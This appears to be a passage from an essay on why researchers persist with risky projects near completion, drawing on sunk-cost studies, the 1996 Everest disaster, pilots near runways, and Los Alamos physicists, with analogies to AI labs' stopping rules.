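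*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 measurements of the sunk-cost effect. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. If one person has already spent money on a project and another hasn't, there is about a 62% chance that the first will be keener to continue. Results varied widely between studies, and most of the studies asked people about imaginary projects. The effect was larger when more time had passed between the first investment and the later decision, which suggests it may be stronger in projects that take months.

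Spending and progress usually increase together. A project that has used 90% of its budget is often about 90% complete, so an experimenter who mentions only the budget may be measuring the effect of being close to completion. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated the two in 1993 by telling people both how much an imaginary research and development project had cost and how near it was to completion. Progress, rather than cost, seemed to drive the decision to continue. In *Too Close to Quit* (1998), they repeated the test with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced business students. They found a strong completion effect in these groups and no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect.

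Since a nearly complete project takes little to finish, some preference for finishing it is reasonable. To find a bias, researchers need to know how strong a sensible person's preference would be.

Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, worked out when players of a simple game should give up on a goal. Thirty volunteers filled a virtual fishing net with octopus, crab or fish over many turns, and earned a reward only when the net was full. A net could hold only one kind of catch, so players who switched lost everything in it. The amounts on offer drifted from turn to turn and occasionally jumped or collapsed. The researchers used a computer model to simulate possible future offers and find which catch would fill the net fastest on average. The model was a fair standard for when to give up because it accounted for what was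 already in the net.

Players held on to their catch longer than the model did, and the difference grew as the net filled. Early on, they might switch either because their current catch had become scarce or because another had become plentiful. Both reasons influenced them less as they neared the end, but the influence of a better alternative declined faster. In a memory test between turns, which had no effect on the game, players remembered the position of the symbol for their current catch more accurately than the positions of the other symbols. Players whose attention was most biased toward their current catch were also the most reluctant to switch.

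Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, part of the brain's frontal lobe, had tracked players' progress. In a separate group of 26 patients with brain injuries, those with damage to this area were less committed to their current catch and did better at the game.

The players risked only a smaller reward, so the experiment cannot show that people ignore danger near a goal, but it suggests how they might. A researcher close to the end of a training run would probably still notice if the run began to fail, because that is a problem with the current goal. But a colleague's suggestion to build a safer model instead might influence the researcher much less than it would have at the start.

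Researchers invest thought as well as money, and for a long time it was unclear whether mental effort produces a sunk-cost effect of its own. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, tested this with 36 students in a lab and 89 people online. Participants chose whether to pursue small projects, each with a stated chance of earning a dollar. To pursue one, they had to do a demanding sum in their heads, though they knew the project's success didn't depend on getting it right. Some projects then required another sum, and participants could continue or give up.

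Participants were much more willing to continue a project than to start one. The researchers' statistical model implies that a typical online participant would start a project with even odds about 62% of the time but continue one about 93% of the time. Some of this gap is probably reasonable, because starting a project could mean doing two sums, while continuing meant doing only one. A better test compares people who had all done one sum already. In both experiments, when the next sum was hard, people whose first sum had been hard were more likely to continue than those whose first sum had been easy. The hard sums also took slightly longer, so time may have contributed to this difference.

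The online participants also filled in a questionnaire on "need for cognition", which measures how much someone enjoys difficult thinking. This is about as close as any of these experiments comes to measuring challenge motivation. Past effort influenced people with high scores more strongly. Bogdanov and colleagues call this result preliminary, and it comes from an exploratory analysis of a single sample. They note that the opposite result would also have made sense, since people who dislike thinking hard might feel that the effort had taken more out of them. The result justifies repeating the experiment with people who solve hard problems for a living.

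How close a project is to completion may also affect how people treat safety. *Decision-making and behavior fluidity* reports a laboratory study in which people cared more about finishing and less about the budget as a project advanced. They devoted the fewest additional resources to safety in the middle of the project, rather than at the end. If AI projects follow the same pattern, a lab that increases its checks just before release may miss the period when people neglect safety most.

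*The Consequences of Completion* links being close to finishing a project with a willingness to hide bad news about it. This is more serious for AI labs than some extra spending. If the researchers who supply the estimates become less forthcoming as a run nears its end, their managers could follow a limit faithfully and still continue when they should have stopped.

### Whether expertise protects people

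Most participants in these studies were students or volunteers with no special knowledge of what they were judging. Evidence on experts is thin and differs from one effect to another. Roth and colleagues describe a study in which certified public accountants and business students made better decisions about a failing property project than psychology students did. They also cite a 1990 study by Garland and others that found no sunk-cost effect among petroleum geologists deciding whether to continue drilling, a kind of decision they knew well. A dry well costs money but also gives geologists evidence about what lies under the next one.

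Across all the studies of whether to continue a project, however, familiarity with economic reasoning made no reliable difference. Only three samples consisted of non-students with such knowledge, so the studies could easily have missed a real benefit. The bank managers in *Too Close to Quit* ignored money already spent, consistent with their training, but still wanted to finish what was nearly complete. Expertise may help people disregard past spending once they know the name for the mistake, but do little to reduce the appeal of finishing a project that is almost done.

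No known experiment has tested any of these effects on AI researchers, and the newest work still relies on students and people recruited online. One reason to expect researchers to do better is that they have more time. The affect heuristic was strongest in students who had five seconds to answer, and students without a deadline showed only a weak link between their judgments of risk and benefit. A lab deciding whether to release a model can take weeks, put its reasoning in writing and ask for objections. Researchers also know far more about their models than the Oregon students knew about nuclear power, so a few favorable paragraphs are unlikely to sway them.

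Experts' resistance, however, may come from experience of failures and accidents. The geologists had dry wells to learn from, and the veteran climbers had spent years seeing which situations cause accidents. AI researchers have no comparable experience of AI catastrophes, because none has happened. In judging that danger, a researcher with fifteen years in the field may be in much the same position as the beginner on the river, with the added disadvantage of having good reason to feel like an expert.

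The completion effect seems the most likely to carry over to AI researchers. It appeared in experienced managers as well as students, and in Holton's game it went beyond what a rational player would do. It requires only a goal and some progress towards it, and every large training run provides both. The effect of benefits on perceived risk held up in a large replication, and it concerns danger to society as a whole, whereas the climbers, cyclists and game players were risking only their own safety or rewards. But it is small, and whether fascination has the same effect as usefulness remains untested. The evidence that flow leads to risk-taking consists of a few modest correlations among people doing sport.

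## Field studies of climbers and pilots who pressed on

In the laboratory, people persisted with a goal longer as they got closer to it, but they risked losing only a small reward. High-altitude climbers risk their lives when they decide whether to keep going, and many set a turnaround time in advance. They use the term "summit fever" for pressing on to the top when conditions warrant turning back. Airline pilots face a milder version of this choice when a storm lies between them and the runway. Records of both groups show people going past sensible limits near a goal despite real danger, but it is much harder to determine why.

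### Everest, May 1996

Two commercial expeditions were on the mountain that month, one led by Rob Hall and the other by Scott Fischer, both celebrated climbers. Each had several guides and eight paying clients. Roberto (2005), in *Teaching Business Leadership Using Non-Business Case Studies*, describes their schedule. Climbers left a camp at 7,900 metres at night, aimed to reach the summit by midday and had to be back in their tents before dark, about eighteen hours in all. Both leaders knew how hard people find it to turn round just below the top, so they insisted on a turnaround time, which Fischer called the "two o'clock rule". Anyone who clearly could not reach the summit by two in the afternoon had to go down, and the guides were to order down anyone who didn't.

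Roberto reports that nearly all the climbers, including both leaders, reached the summit after 2 p.m. Many were still descending in a blizzard after midnight. Hall and Fischer were among the five people who died.

One of the others was Doug Hansen, a client of Hall's. An article on the disaster by the business school ESCP quotes him as saying "I've put too much of myself into this mountain to quit now". It adds that Hall went up with Hansen knowing that they lacked the oxygen and strength to get down. Neither man survived, so the claim about what Hall knew is a guess.

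### Rival explanations

Christopher Kayes, who teaches organisational behaviour, blamed the goal itself, first in a 2004 article on how learning broke down in the teams and then in a book, *Destructive Goal Pursuit*. The book's second chapter, *The 1996 mount everest climbing disaster* (Kayes, 2006), describes how a climber who succeeds on short, easy routes looks for something harder and craves more after each summit. Kayes argued that a goal pursued for long enough becomes part of a person's identity, so turning back means giving up an idea of who they are as well as a summit. Kayes coined "goalodicy" for the harm that pursuing a goal can do in this way.

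A team learns when its members notice that conditions have changed, tell one another and revise the plan. In Kayes's analysis, the Everest teams had one narrow purpose and depended on their leaders, so they couldn't revise the plan once the leaders fell behind. Kayes adds in a later chapter that the turnaround time "becomes easy to ignore" in the afternoon sunshine. The chapter describes late mornings near the summit in May as clear and almost pleasant, and climbers on bottled oxygen as euphoric.

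Of all the explanations, Kayes's gives the most weight to challenge motivation, because it starts with a taste for harder and harder problems. It is also difficult to test, because the sunk-cost effect predicts the same behaviour. Hansen's remark could express an identity bound up with Everest, or it could reflect the great deal of money and effort he had already spent.

Roberto's explanation combines errors of judgment with people's failure to speak up. The leaders were very confident, and their recent expeditions had enjoyed mild weather. ESCP's summary of his work suggests that the mild weather led them to underestimate the chance of a storm, although older records showed that storms were common. But several people on the mountain saw the danger. Neil Beidleman, a guide on Fischer's team, had serious doubts about climbing so late but didn't voice them because he was "considered the third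 guide". Fischer was visibly exhausted, and nobody suggested that he go down. Hall had told his team that he would "tolerate no dissension up there". He meant to stop clients from arguing when he ordered them to turn back, but as a result nobody challenged him when he failed to turn back himself.

The evidence that team members stayed silent is better than the evidence that Hall and Fischer were biased. Beidleman and others said afterwards that they had held back, whereas the biases have to be inferred from what Hall and Fischer did. Silence also explains how a mistake by two people could endanger everyone following them.

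Commercial guiding may have made matters worse. Gülnur Tumbat and Russell Belk studied paying clients on Everest and expected to find a communal spirit, but found people jostling for position and arguing over who deserved to be there, according to *Climbing Mount Everest* (2010), a press release on their work. Clients who had paid more than $50,000 were intent on personal distinctions such as being the first British woman to the top. Such rivalry could keep people climbing whether or not they found the climb absorbing. Commercial trips are not necessarily deadlier, though. Westhoff, Koepsell and Littell (2012) analysed Himalayan expeditions from 1970 to 2010 and estimated that the odds of dying were 37% lower on commercial climbs, but the difference could have been due to chance.

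Climbers may press on because altitude impairs their thinking, even if their judgment is sound at sea level. The anaesthetist Paul Firth told Scienceline (2009) that people take climbers who die on Everest for "cowboys", when in fact fluid is leaking into their brains and impairing their thinking. At extreme altitude, confusion can set in before the headache that would normally warn a climber to descend. If this explains most of what happened in the 1996 disaster, we can learn little from it about AI researchers, who aren't short of oxygen when they make decisions.

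Crowding is the weakest of these explanations. Bottlenecks formed on the route that day, and they can explain why climbers were late, but not why they carried on despite being late. Huey, Carroll and colleagues (2020), in *Mountaineers on Mount Everest*, found no effect of crowding in 2018 and 2019. In 2019, two-thirds of summit attempts took place on two days. About 1.0% of the climbers who went up on those days died, compared with 1.2% on quieter days. However, climbers crowd together when the weather is good, which could hide some of the harm.

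### Elite climbers on turning back

The best mountaineers offer a test of whether love of a challenge is enough to make people press on, because if it is, they should be the worst at stopping. In *The thin line*, Crust, Swann and Allen-Collinson (2016) interviewed 14 of them, who had climbed an average of four or five peaks above 8,000 metres and whom the researchers or other climbers considered mentally tough. All 14 said they enjoyed mountaineering, and they consistently said that the risk and the test of skill drew them to it. One said, "I love the risk factor".

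Most of the climbers nonetheless described themselves as careful. They watched the snow, the time and their own bodies, and many had turned back. One climber went down from K2 after noticing that his mental picture of himself on the summit was fading and being replaced by one of himself unable to reach any camp. Several thought that turning round took more toughness than going on, especially with the summit in view after seven weeks and $60,000. Some had come to treat the summit as a "bonus".

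They also described climbers who were "too tough". Expedition doctors said the toughest climbers played down their symptoms, and sometimes avoided the doctor altogether, because they feared being sent down the mountain. On K2, another climber told one of the interviewees "summit or die, either way I win", then reached the summit and died.

The same climber can belong to both groups, so a fixed difference in character does not separate them. One man had turned back on Makalu within sight of the top, certain he could reach it and almost certain he would not get down. On Shishapangma, he carried on three hours behind schedule in worsening weather because his partner was close to a landmark achievement and it felt like "now or never". They had to spend the night out high on the mountain, and were lucky that the weather was better the next morning.

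Everyone in the sample loved the challenge, so that love cannot explain why some climbers stopped and others didn't. This fits the earlier finding that cyclists who could not control their passion took more risks than those who merely enjoyed riding. But the interviews are biased in the climbers' favor. The climbers were recalling events from across long careers, and they mostly described their own good decisions and other people's bad ones. Crust and colleagues could also interview only climbers who had survived.

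### How a turnaround time works, and who can waive it

A turnaround time is a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which an activity must halt. Under the first section's go-ahead rule, a climber should turn back when the expected loss from continuing exceeds the value of the summit. Someone exhausted and short of oxygen can't reliably estimate that loss. The climber therefore estimates it beforehand, at an altitude where thinking is easy, and converts the answer into a time of day that can later be checked on a watch.

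A turnaround time can stand in for danger because darkness comes at a known hour and oxygen runs out at a roughly known rate. It also guards against the natural mistake of thinking that a climber near the summit is nearly finished. A climber a hundred metres below the top still has the whole descent ahead, unlike a researcher whose training run is almost complete. *Mortality on Mount Everest, 1921-2006* (Firth, Zheng and colleagues, 2008) reports that 53 of the 94 people who died after climbing above 8,000 metres did so on the way down from the summit.

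Any such rule will sometimes turn back a person who would have been safe. A strong climber ten minutes from the summit at two o'clock, in still air, has a reasonable case for an exception. But someone would have to weigh the weather, the climber's strength and the value of the summit on the spot, under the same pressures the rule was meant to shut out. If climbers make that decision for themselves, the rule only reminds them to turn back and no longer binds them.

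Hall and Fischer had dealt with this problem for their clients, whom a guide could order down, but no one had the authority to order Hall or Fischer down. Several of the guides Crust and colleagues interviewed had turned clients back on Everest, and one spoke of grabbing them by the collar because he did not want to phone their mothers. This arrangement works because the guide cares more about the client's survival than about the summit, and it weakens when the guide's business depends on getting clients to the top. One of the climbers thought some guides had felt obliged to get their clients up and "broke their own rules".

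The evidence that turnaround times save lives is suggestive. In Firth and colleagues' comparison of summit times, the median was between nine and ten in the morning for survivors and between one and two in the afternoon for those who died. But exhaustion both slows climbers and kills them, and Firth and colleagues read the late arrivals partly as an early symptom of it. Turning round may come too late for someone already exhausted, and 16 of the 94 had died after turning back below the summit. The choice of hour matters too. At least half of those who died after reaching the summit had got there before two o'clock, so even perfect enforcement of Fischer's rule would not have turned them back.

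No known study compares expeditions that enforced a turnaround time with expeditions that did not. The closest thing to a comparison from 1996 is a single case. *20 years later mount everest tragedy* (Roberto, 2016) recounts that Ed Viesturs and David Breashears, who led a team making an IMAX film, turned around while Hall's and Fischer's teams continued. Viesturs and Breashears later helped rescue the survivors.

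### Counting those who went on and lived

People usually apply the label "summit fever" after a death, and describe a climber who passes the turnaround time but survives as determined. If these survivors aren't counted, pressing on will look far more deadly than it is. An expedition leader in Crust's study similarly said that climbers mostly judge a decision by how it turned out. Observers also have a motive for blaming the dead. *Lessons from Everest*, Psych Safety's summary of an earlier article by Roberto, points out that attributing a disaster to individual error lets ambitious onlookers believe they would have done better.

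Firth's figures allow a rough estimate of how many late climbers survived. About a quarter of the summiters who survived, and three-quarters of those who died, reached the top after some point between 11 a.m. and noon. Just under 2% of all those who descended from the summit by the standard routes died. If the cutoff was the same for both groups, about 95% of the later arrivals survived. Their death rate of about 5% was roughly eight times the 0.6% rate among earlier arrivals.

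The death rate alone cannot show that climbers who press on misjudged the risk. Most of them survive, and someone who wants the summit badly enough might knowingly accept a 5% risk of death. Westhoff and colleagues found that reaching a summit raised the odds of death by half. They mentioned summit fever as one possible reason, but also listed fatigue and longer exposure, which would affect even the most level-headed climber.

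The 1996 case still counts as an example despite this objection. Hall and Fischer had announced a limit and explained it, then passed it although nothing had made a late descent safer. That would have been a moved limit even if the night had been calm and everyone had lived. To find out how common this is, researchers would need to know what limits climbers had set and compare everyone who passed them with everyone who obeyed. Firth and colleagues took summit times from the Himalayan Database, the main archive of climbs in Nepal, but those times do not show what limits the climbers had set.

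Records from the same archive show that Everest has become easier and safer. Huey and colleagues studied 5,324 people making their first attempt. About a third reached the top and 1.6% died in 1990–2005, compared with about two-thirds and 1.0% in 2006–2019. The most recent count, *Updates to mortality on Mount Everest* (Dodge, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), concerns the descent, when summit fever should be most dangerous. Among climbers on the standard routes in spring, deaths on the way down from the summit fell from 3.0% in 1982–2006 to 0.8% in 2007–2024. Dodge and colleagues point to fixed ropes, better forecasts and oxygen equipment, and more support from Sherpas. Nothing suggests that climbers became less eager, so better arrangements seem to have reduced the danger without a change of temperament, as at Los Alamos after the criticality accidents.

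Two studies of Himalayan climbers found no sign that experience improved survival. Westhoff and colleagues examined 23,295 climbs on peaks above 8,000 metres and found that a climber's odds of death did not change with each additional Himalayan expedition. They estimated that, of Himalayan climbers overall, about 10% would be dead after seven expeditions and 20% after fifteen. Huey and colleagues found no link between experience in Nepal and survival on Everest, although experienced climbers were somewhat more likely to reach the top (67.6% against 61.5%). Veterans may learn to climb more safely but then choose harder climbs, which would offset the gain. The measures of experience are also crude, since Huey's records only whether someone had tried another peak in or bordering Nepal. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that experienced people judge danger better, as the sport climbers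 in the previous section appeared to.

When a journalist confronted Viesturs with the death rates, he replied that they did not apply to him, because he learned something on every climb and so "the risk actually goes down". Yet he was one of the two leaders who turned back in 1996. A person can be overconfident about the odds in general and still stop on the day, so knowing what AI researchers say about risk is not enough to know how they will behave near a goal.

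### Pilots close to the runway

Mountaineering statistics leave it unclear whether thin air explains the behaviour and whether anyone would have noticed it without the deaths. A study of airline pilots avoids both problems. Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), in *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, combined flight tracks with weather radar for aircraft arriving in the Dallas–Fort Worth area on nine stormy days in 1997. They recorded whether the aircraft flew through or around the storm in each of nearly 2,000 encounters, the great majority of which nobody would otherwise have remembered.

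Pilots flew through the storm about two-thirds of the time. Far from the airport, a statistical model correctly predicted more than 80% of their choices from the storm's intensity, the extent of light and heavy rain, and the distance to the airport. Within 20 to 30 kilometres of the airport, the weather no longer affected their choices, and almost everyone flew through. Air traffic controllers' rule of thumb was that pilots generally avoid storms of level 3 or above on the six-level scale used in American radar displays, but these pilots flew through levels 3, 4 and 5.

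Pilots were also more likely to fly through a storm when they were more than 15 minutes late, when they were following another aircraft, and after dark. Rhoda and Pawlak found no significant difference between airlines, so one company's lax culture is unlikely to be responsible. Dallas was not unusual, either. The introduction to *Aircraft Encounters with Thunderstorms in Enroute vs. Terminal Airspace above Memphis, Tennessee* (Rhoda, Kocab and Pawlak, 2002) describes frequent flights through storms near destination airports as a "surprising fact" that recent studies had documented.

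Each of these patterns has an innocent explanation. An aircraft about to land has less room to go round a storm and will soon be out of it. If the aircraft ahead got through safely, that is evidence that the next one can too. Pilots running late may have felt pressure to keep to the timetable, but storms themselves also make flights late. Radar tracks cannot show which of these reasons the pilots had in mind.

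Interviews come closer to that. For *Situational pressures on aviation decision making* (2009), Bearman, Paletz and Orasanu interviewed 28 pilots in Alaska about challenging flights and looked for the pressures they had faced. One was "goal seduction", in which the attraction of a goal draws a pilot on. Its counterpart, "situation aversion", is a push away from something unpleasant. Goal seduction describes Hansen on Everest reasonably well. However, the pilots were recounting past flights, so their stories have the same weakness as the climbers'.

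Airlines also rely on pilots to apply a stopping rule to themselves. If an aircraft is not properly lined up and under control as it nears the runway, the pilot can break off the landing and try again. In a Flight Safety Foundation study, pilots relived the minutes before that decision and answered questions about fatigue, social pressure and what they believed about their company's policy. Their beliefs about the policy matter because a rule that pilots think nobody enforces is little better than Hall's.

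The thrill of a challenge does not easily explain the Dallas result. Landing an airliner there is routine work, yet the pilots became much less cautious close to the runway. If being near the end and on a schedule can have this effect on well-trained people who are not especially excited about the goal, then a lab relaxing a limit late in a project does not show that its researchers are driven by excitement about the problem. Excitement might add to the effect, but these studies do not show how much.

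### From the mountain to the lab

Unlike climbers, who agree on where the summit is and go home after reaching it, AI labs have no agreed endpoint. When a training run ends, a larger one is usually already planned, so the closest comparison is Kayes's climber, for whom each peak leads to a higher one. Each run still has its own finish line, which is enough for the completion effect. The danger may also come after the apparent finish, as it does on Everest, because a model can do the most harm once people are using it.

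AI labs also have no known measurement that rises with danger as dependably as the time of day does on a mountain. Even on Everest, the weather was a poor guide. Firth and colleagues judged that worsening weather played a part in only a quarter of the May deaths they examined. But climbers knew when the sun would set. AI researchers can test what a model can do, and labs' safety frameworks attach safeguards to the results, but these tests are disputed, so a limit based on them is easier to reinterpret than a two o'clock turnaround time.

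In other respects a lab is better placed. Its staff can stop for two weeks without risking their lives, and they can hand the decision to somebody who is rested, well informed and has no stake in the result, whereas Hall had nobody like that above him.

The greatest difference is in who gains from stopping. A climber who turns back gives up the summit for their own safety. A capabilities researcher who argues for halting a run gives up a result they may have wanted for years, while most of the added safety goes to strangers. Airline pilots fall between the two, since caution protects both them and passengers who did not choose to fly into a storm. Even so, pilots near Dallas flew through storms rather than around them.

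## Weapons physicists and biologists: who went on and who stopped

Unlike climbers and pilots, who share the danger they accept, scientists who build weapons mostly impose it on strangers. The best-known explanation for this comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos during the Second World War. He told a government hearing in 1954 that when people see something "technically sweet", they "go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. Geoffrey Hinton has borrowed the phrase to explain his own work on AI. If Oppenheimer was right, researchers will set aside almost any scruple for a beautiful enough problem, and it would be naive to expect them to stop.

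### The weapon Oppenheimer had in mind

Oppenheimer made the remark while explaining his changing advice on the hydrogen bomb, though people often quote it as if it were about the atomic bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an edition of the hearing transcript, places it on 13 April, the second day. A hydrogen bomb, which fuses light nuclei rather than splitting heavy ones, can be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. Oppenheimer mentioned the atomic bomb only as an earlier example of the same pattern, saying he did not think anybody had opposed making it.

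Oppenheimer had to explain why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, he chaired a committee of scientists that advised the US government not to develop it. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes an exchange from the hearing about a statement he had signed at the time, which said that such a bomb "should never be produced". Oppenheimer agreed that the statement opposed the whole programme, not just a rushed one.

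The design available in 1949 relied on the heat of an atomic bomb to ignite a large vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and nobody could show that it would work. Early in 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a better design, in which the atomic explosion first compresses the fusion fuel. Oppenheimer testified that he could not imagine the committee's report having the same tone if it had known in 1949 what it learned by early 1951. Later in the hearing he called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" and said the new design was so sweet that only the military, political and human questions remained.

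The advisers may have abandoned "never" in less than two years because the physics had become attractive, but the new design also changed the facts. In 1949 they could hope that nobody would manage to build the weapon. After 1951 they had to assume that if American physicists could do it, Soviet physicists could too. American restraint would prevent less harm, so the danger added by going ahead, *p* in the first section's rule, would be smaller. An adviser could have changed sides for that reason even if he found the design dull.

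Oppenheimer also had a motive for phrasing it this way. The charges against him included opposing the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds, according to the narrator of part two of the 1981 documentary *The Day after Trinity*. It helped his defence to say that he had disliked a bad design and that scientists naturally go ahead with a good one. He was not one of the new bomb's designers and had largely stayed out of the work he was describing. His famous sentence, spoken under accusation, is a general claim about scientists rather than a confession.

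### Los Alamos after the German threat

Accounts by people who did the work are better evidence. Many physicists had joined the atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late in 1944 American intelligence learned that the German effort had failed, and shortly afterwards Los Alamos moved to a six-day week. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the laboratory tested its bomb on 16 July in the explosion code-named Trinity.

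Robert Wilson, one of the laboratory's senior experimental physicists, said in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany fell. He could not understand why he hadn't, except that leaving "simply was not in the air". Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist on the project, recalled that nobody slowed down, because "the machinery had caught us in its trap" and they were anxious to make the bomb work. Richard Feynman told the BBC in 1981 that he had joined because of the German danger. When Germany was defeated, it never occurred to him to reconsider, which he called immoral.

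These men describe failing to reconsider their work when the facts changed. None describes concluding that the danger was small or deciding that the pleasure of the work was worth the danger. This resembles the fishing game, in which players took less notice of better alternatives as their nets filled. Fatigue probably contributed too, since Wilson remembered working almost every night until he nearly dropped.

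Frank Oppenheimer's memory of Hiroshima bears most directly on imposed risk. When the laboratory's loudspeaker announced the bombing, his first thought was relief that the bomb wasn't a dud, but he felt horror at the deaths before the sentence was over. He said that until then he had not really thought of "all those flattened people". This admission is easier to believe because it reflects badly on him, and it fits the first section's suggestion that excitement can keep attention off the people affected.

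Wilson also remembered organising a meeting at the laboratory on what the bomb would mean for civilisation, although Robert Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of it. Between 30 and 50 people came and discussed whether to go on. Oppenheimer argued against keeping the bomb secret, saying the world should know such a weapon was possible while it was setting up the United Nations. Wilson said everyone agreed and went back to work as hard as they could. So some of them did reconsider, and they found a respectable reason to continue. They may have been persuaded by the argument, or glad of any argument that let them finish. It is unclear from Wilson's account which is true, but the account does show that "automatons", his own word for them, was too harsh.

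The physicist Freeman Dyson was not at Los Alamos during the war, but he later met many of its young veterans, who remembered their time there as the most marvellous of their lives. He said in the film that he had felt "the glitter of nuclear weapons" himself, and called it "irresistible if you come to them as a scientist". He then spoke mostly of power, of releasing the energy that fuels the stars and lifting a million tons of rock into the sky. The attraction of power is different from the attraction of a challenge, because the power a solution gives need not depend on how hard the problem is.

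Dyson worked in 1958 on Project Orion, a plan to propel a spaceship with nuclear explosions, and told Retro Report that the feeling was "intoxicating". Yet in 1963 he spoke before the Senate in favour of the treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, which ended any prospect of flying Orion. It took him several years, but he gave up something he called irresistible.

All of these people were speaking decades later, when they knew about Hiroshima and the arms race. Their testimony is good evidence of what they felt, but poor evidence that the feeling caused anything, since nobody can remember what they would have done without it. In hindsight, people also have reasons to prefer one story to another. A man who says the machinery trapped him admits guilt but shares it with everyone else involved. Other veterans preferred to be remembered as patriots. Dyson recalled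 that they were angry when Oppenheimer said physicists had "known sin", because they thought they had done honest technical work to win a war. A viewer who saw only the regretful veterans would overestimate how many had felt torn.

### Three chances in a million

The Los Alamos physicists also considered whether their bomb might destroy the world. In a 1991 interview that Horgan (2023) published in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Hans Bethe recalled that Teller raised the question at Berkeley in 1942. Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer thought it "a terrible possibility" and took it to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe did the first calculation and found ignition extremely unlikely.

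Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in a 1946 report. A patch of very hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, and the reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Where the physicists were unsure of a quantity, they chose the more dangerous value, assuming for instance that nitrogen nuclei fuse far more readily than was likely. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. In a comment that Horgan reprints, the historian Alex Wellerstein explains that the margin was smallest at tens of billions of degrees, where the loss was about 1.6 times the gain. No weapon they were considering could heat the air that much. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and experiments had not tested all of it.

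The better-known version of the story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote in 1959 that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth were more than about three in a million. According to Buck, the calculated chance was slightly less, so the work went on. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage and what Bethe wrote in reply after another physicist repeated the figure in 1975: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

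Compton's limit, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, would be a remarkable stopping rule if he really set it in advance. With about 2.3 billion people alive, it means roughly 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war was causing each day, so someone who counted only the living could defend it. But the figure was first published fourteen years after the test, by another writer, and the surviving report compares rates of energy gain and loss, which do not yield a probability. Horgan also misreports the figure as one in three million.

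Bethe was right about the physics, but his certainty seems to have grown with time. Time reported that soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) argued that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins". The air around an explosion would reach about a million degrees, he wrote, compared with twenty million at the centre of a star, where comparable reactions take millions of years. He added that a detailed check would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by the time Horgan interviewed him and played down the lingering concern. Teller had a second group redo the analysis in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test.

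Although the air either can burn or can't, probability did matter in one sense, because a physicist in 1945 had to consider that the calculation might be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake, and a 1 in 100 chance that such a mistake concealed a real danger. The risk would then be 10 in a million, more than three times the limit Buck reported, however reassuring the calculation itself was.

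The ignition calculations are evidence that excitement did not make the physicists careless about danger in general. They examined a far-fetched catastrophe, leaned towards pessimistic assumptions and repeated the work for a new weapon. But ignition was also an interesting physics problem, and they could solve it without stopping work on the bomb. Such calculations could not resolve the more likely dangers, which were the use of the bomb on cities and an arms race. Bethe wrote in 1946 that atomic war was an immeasurably greater danger than ignition. Enthusiasm may influence which dangers researchers study more than it lowers their estimates of the dangers they have studied.

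Bethe used nuclear theory to rule out the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. AI researchers have no comparable theory, so no one can confirm or refute a 10% estimate of the chance of extinction in the same way.

### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, originally worked on the bomb for the same reason as many of his colleagues, to deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its own bomb, Rotblat asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

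Rotblat's 1985 essay, excerpted as *Rotblat Account*, describes the reasons other scientists gave him for staying. The most common was "pure and simple scientific curiosity", the urge to find out whether the calculations were right. Those who gave this reason thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. This matches Oppenheimer's description of scientists who build first and argue later, and Rotblat, who had left, had no need to excuse his own conduct. Others said that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or that leaving would hurt their careers.

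Rotblat's account is about the strongest testimony for challenge motivation in the nuclear record, but it describes only scientists with a social conscience, whom he considered a minority. Most of the others, he thought, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let somebody else decide how to use it. If so, they had no scruples for curiosity to overcome. Rotblat also relied on private conversations, some of them long after the war, and did not say how many people he had asked. His account presents him favorably, as the exception, but he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

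*Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once Germany was out of the race. Leaving was harder than resigning from a university. Security agents had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He refuted it, but the laboratory's intelligence chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

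Wilson said he knew of nobody who had left or even suggested leaving, but allowed that there might have been someone. One colleague had left about four and a half months before Germany's surrender, and the authorities had kept the reason secret. Leaving may have seemed unthinkable to the staff at Los Alamos partly because they never learned that a colleague had chosen to do so.

Rotblat's purpose worked much like a stopping rule because it depended on a fact he could check. Feynman started with a similar purpose but forgot to check whether it still applied, so a clear reason to start is not enough to make someone stop. Rotblat's departure also did not visibly slow work on the bomb, which suggests that one person's refusal may do little for the people in danger unless others follow, even though it protects that person's conscience.

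### The gene-splicing pause

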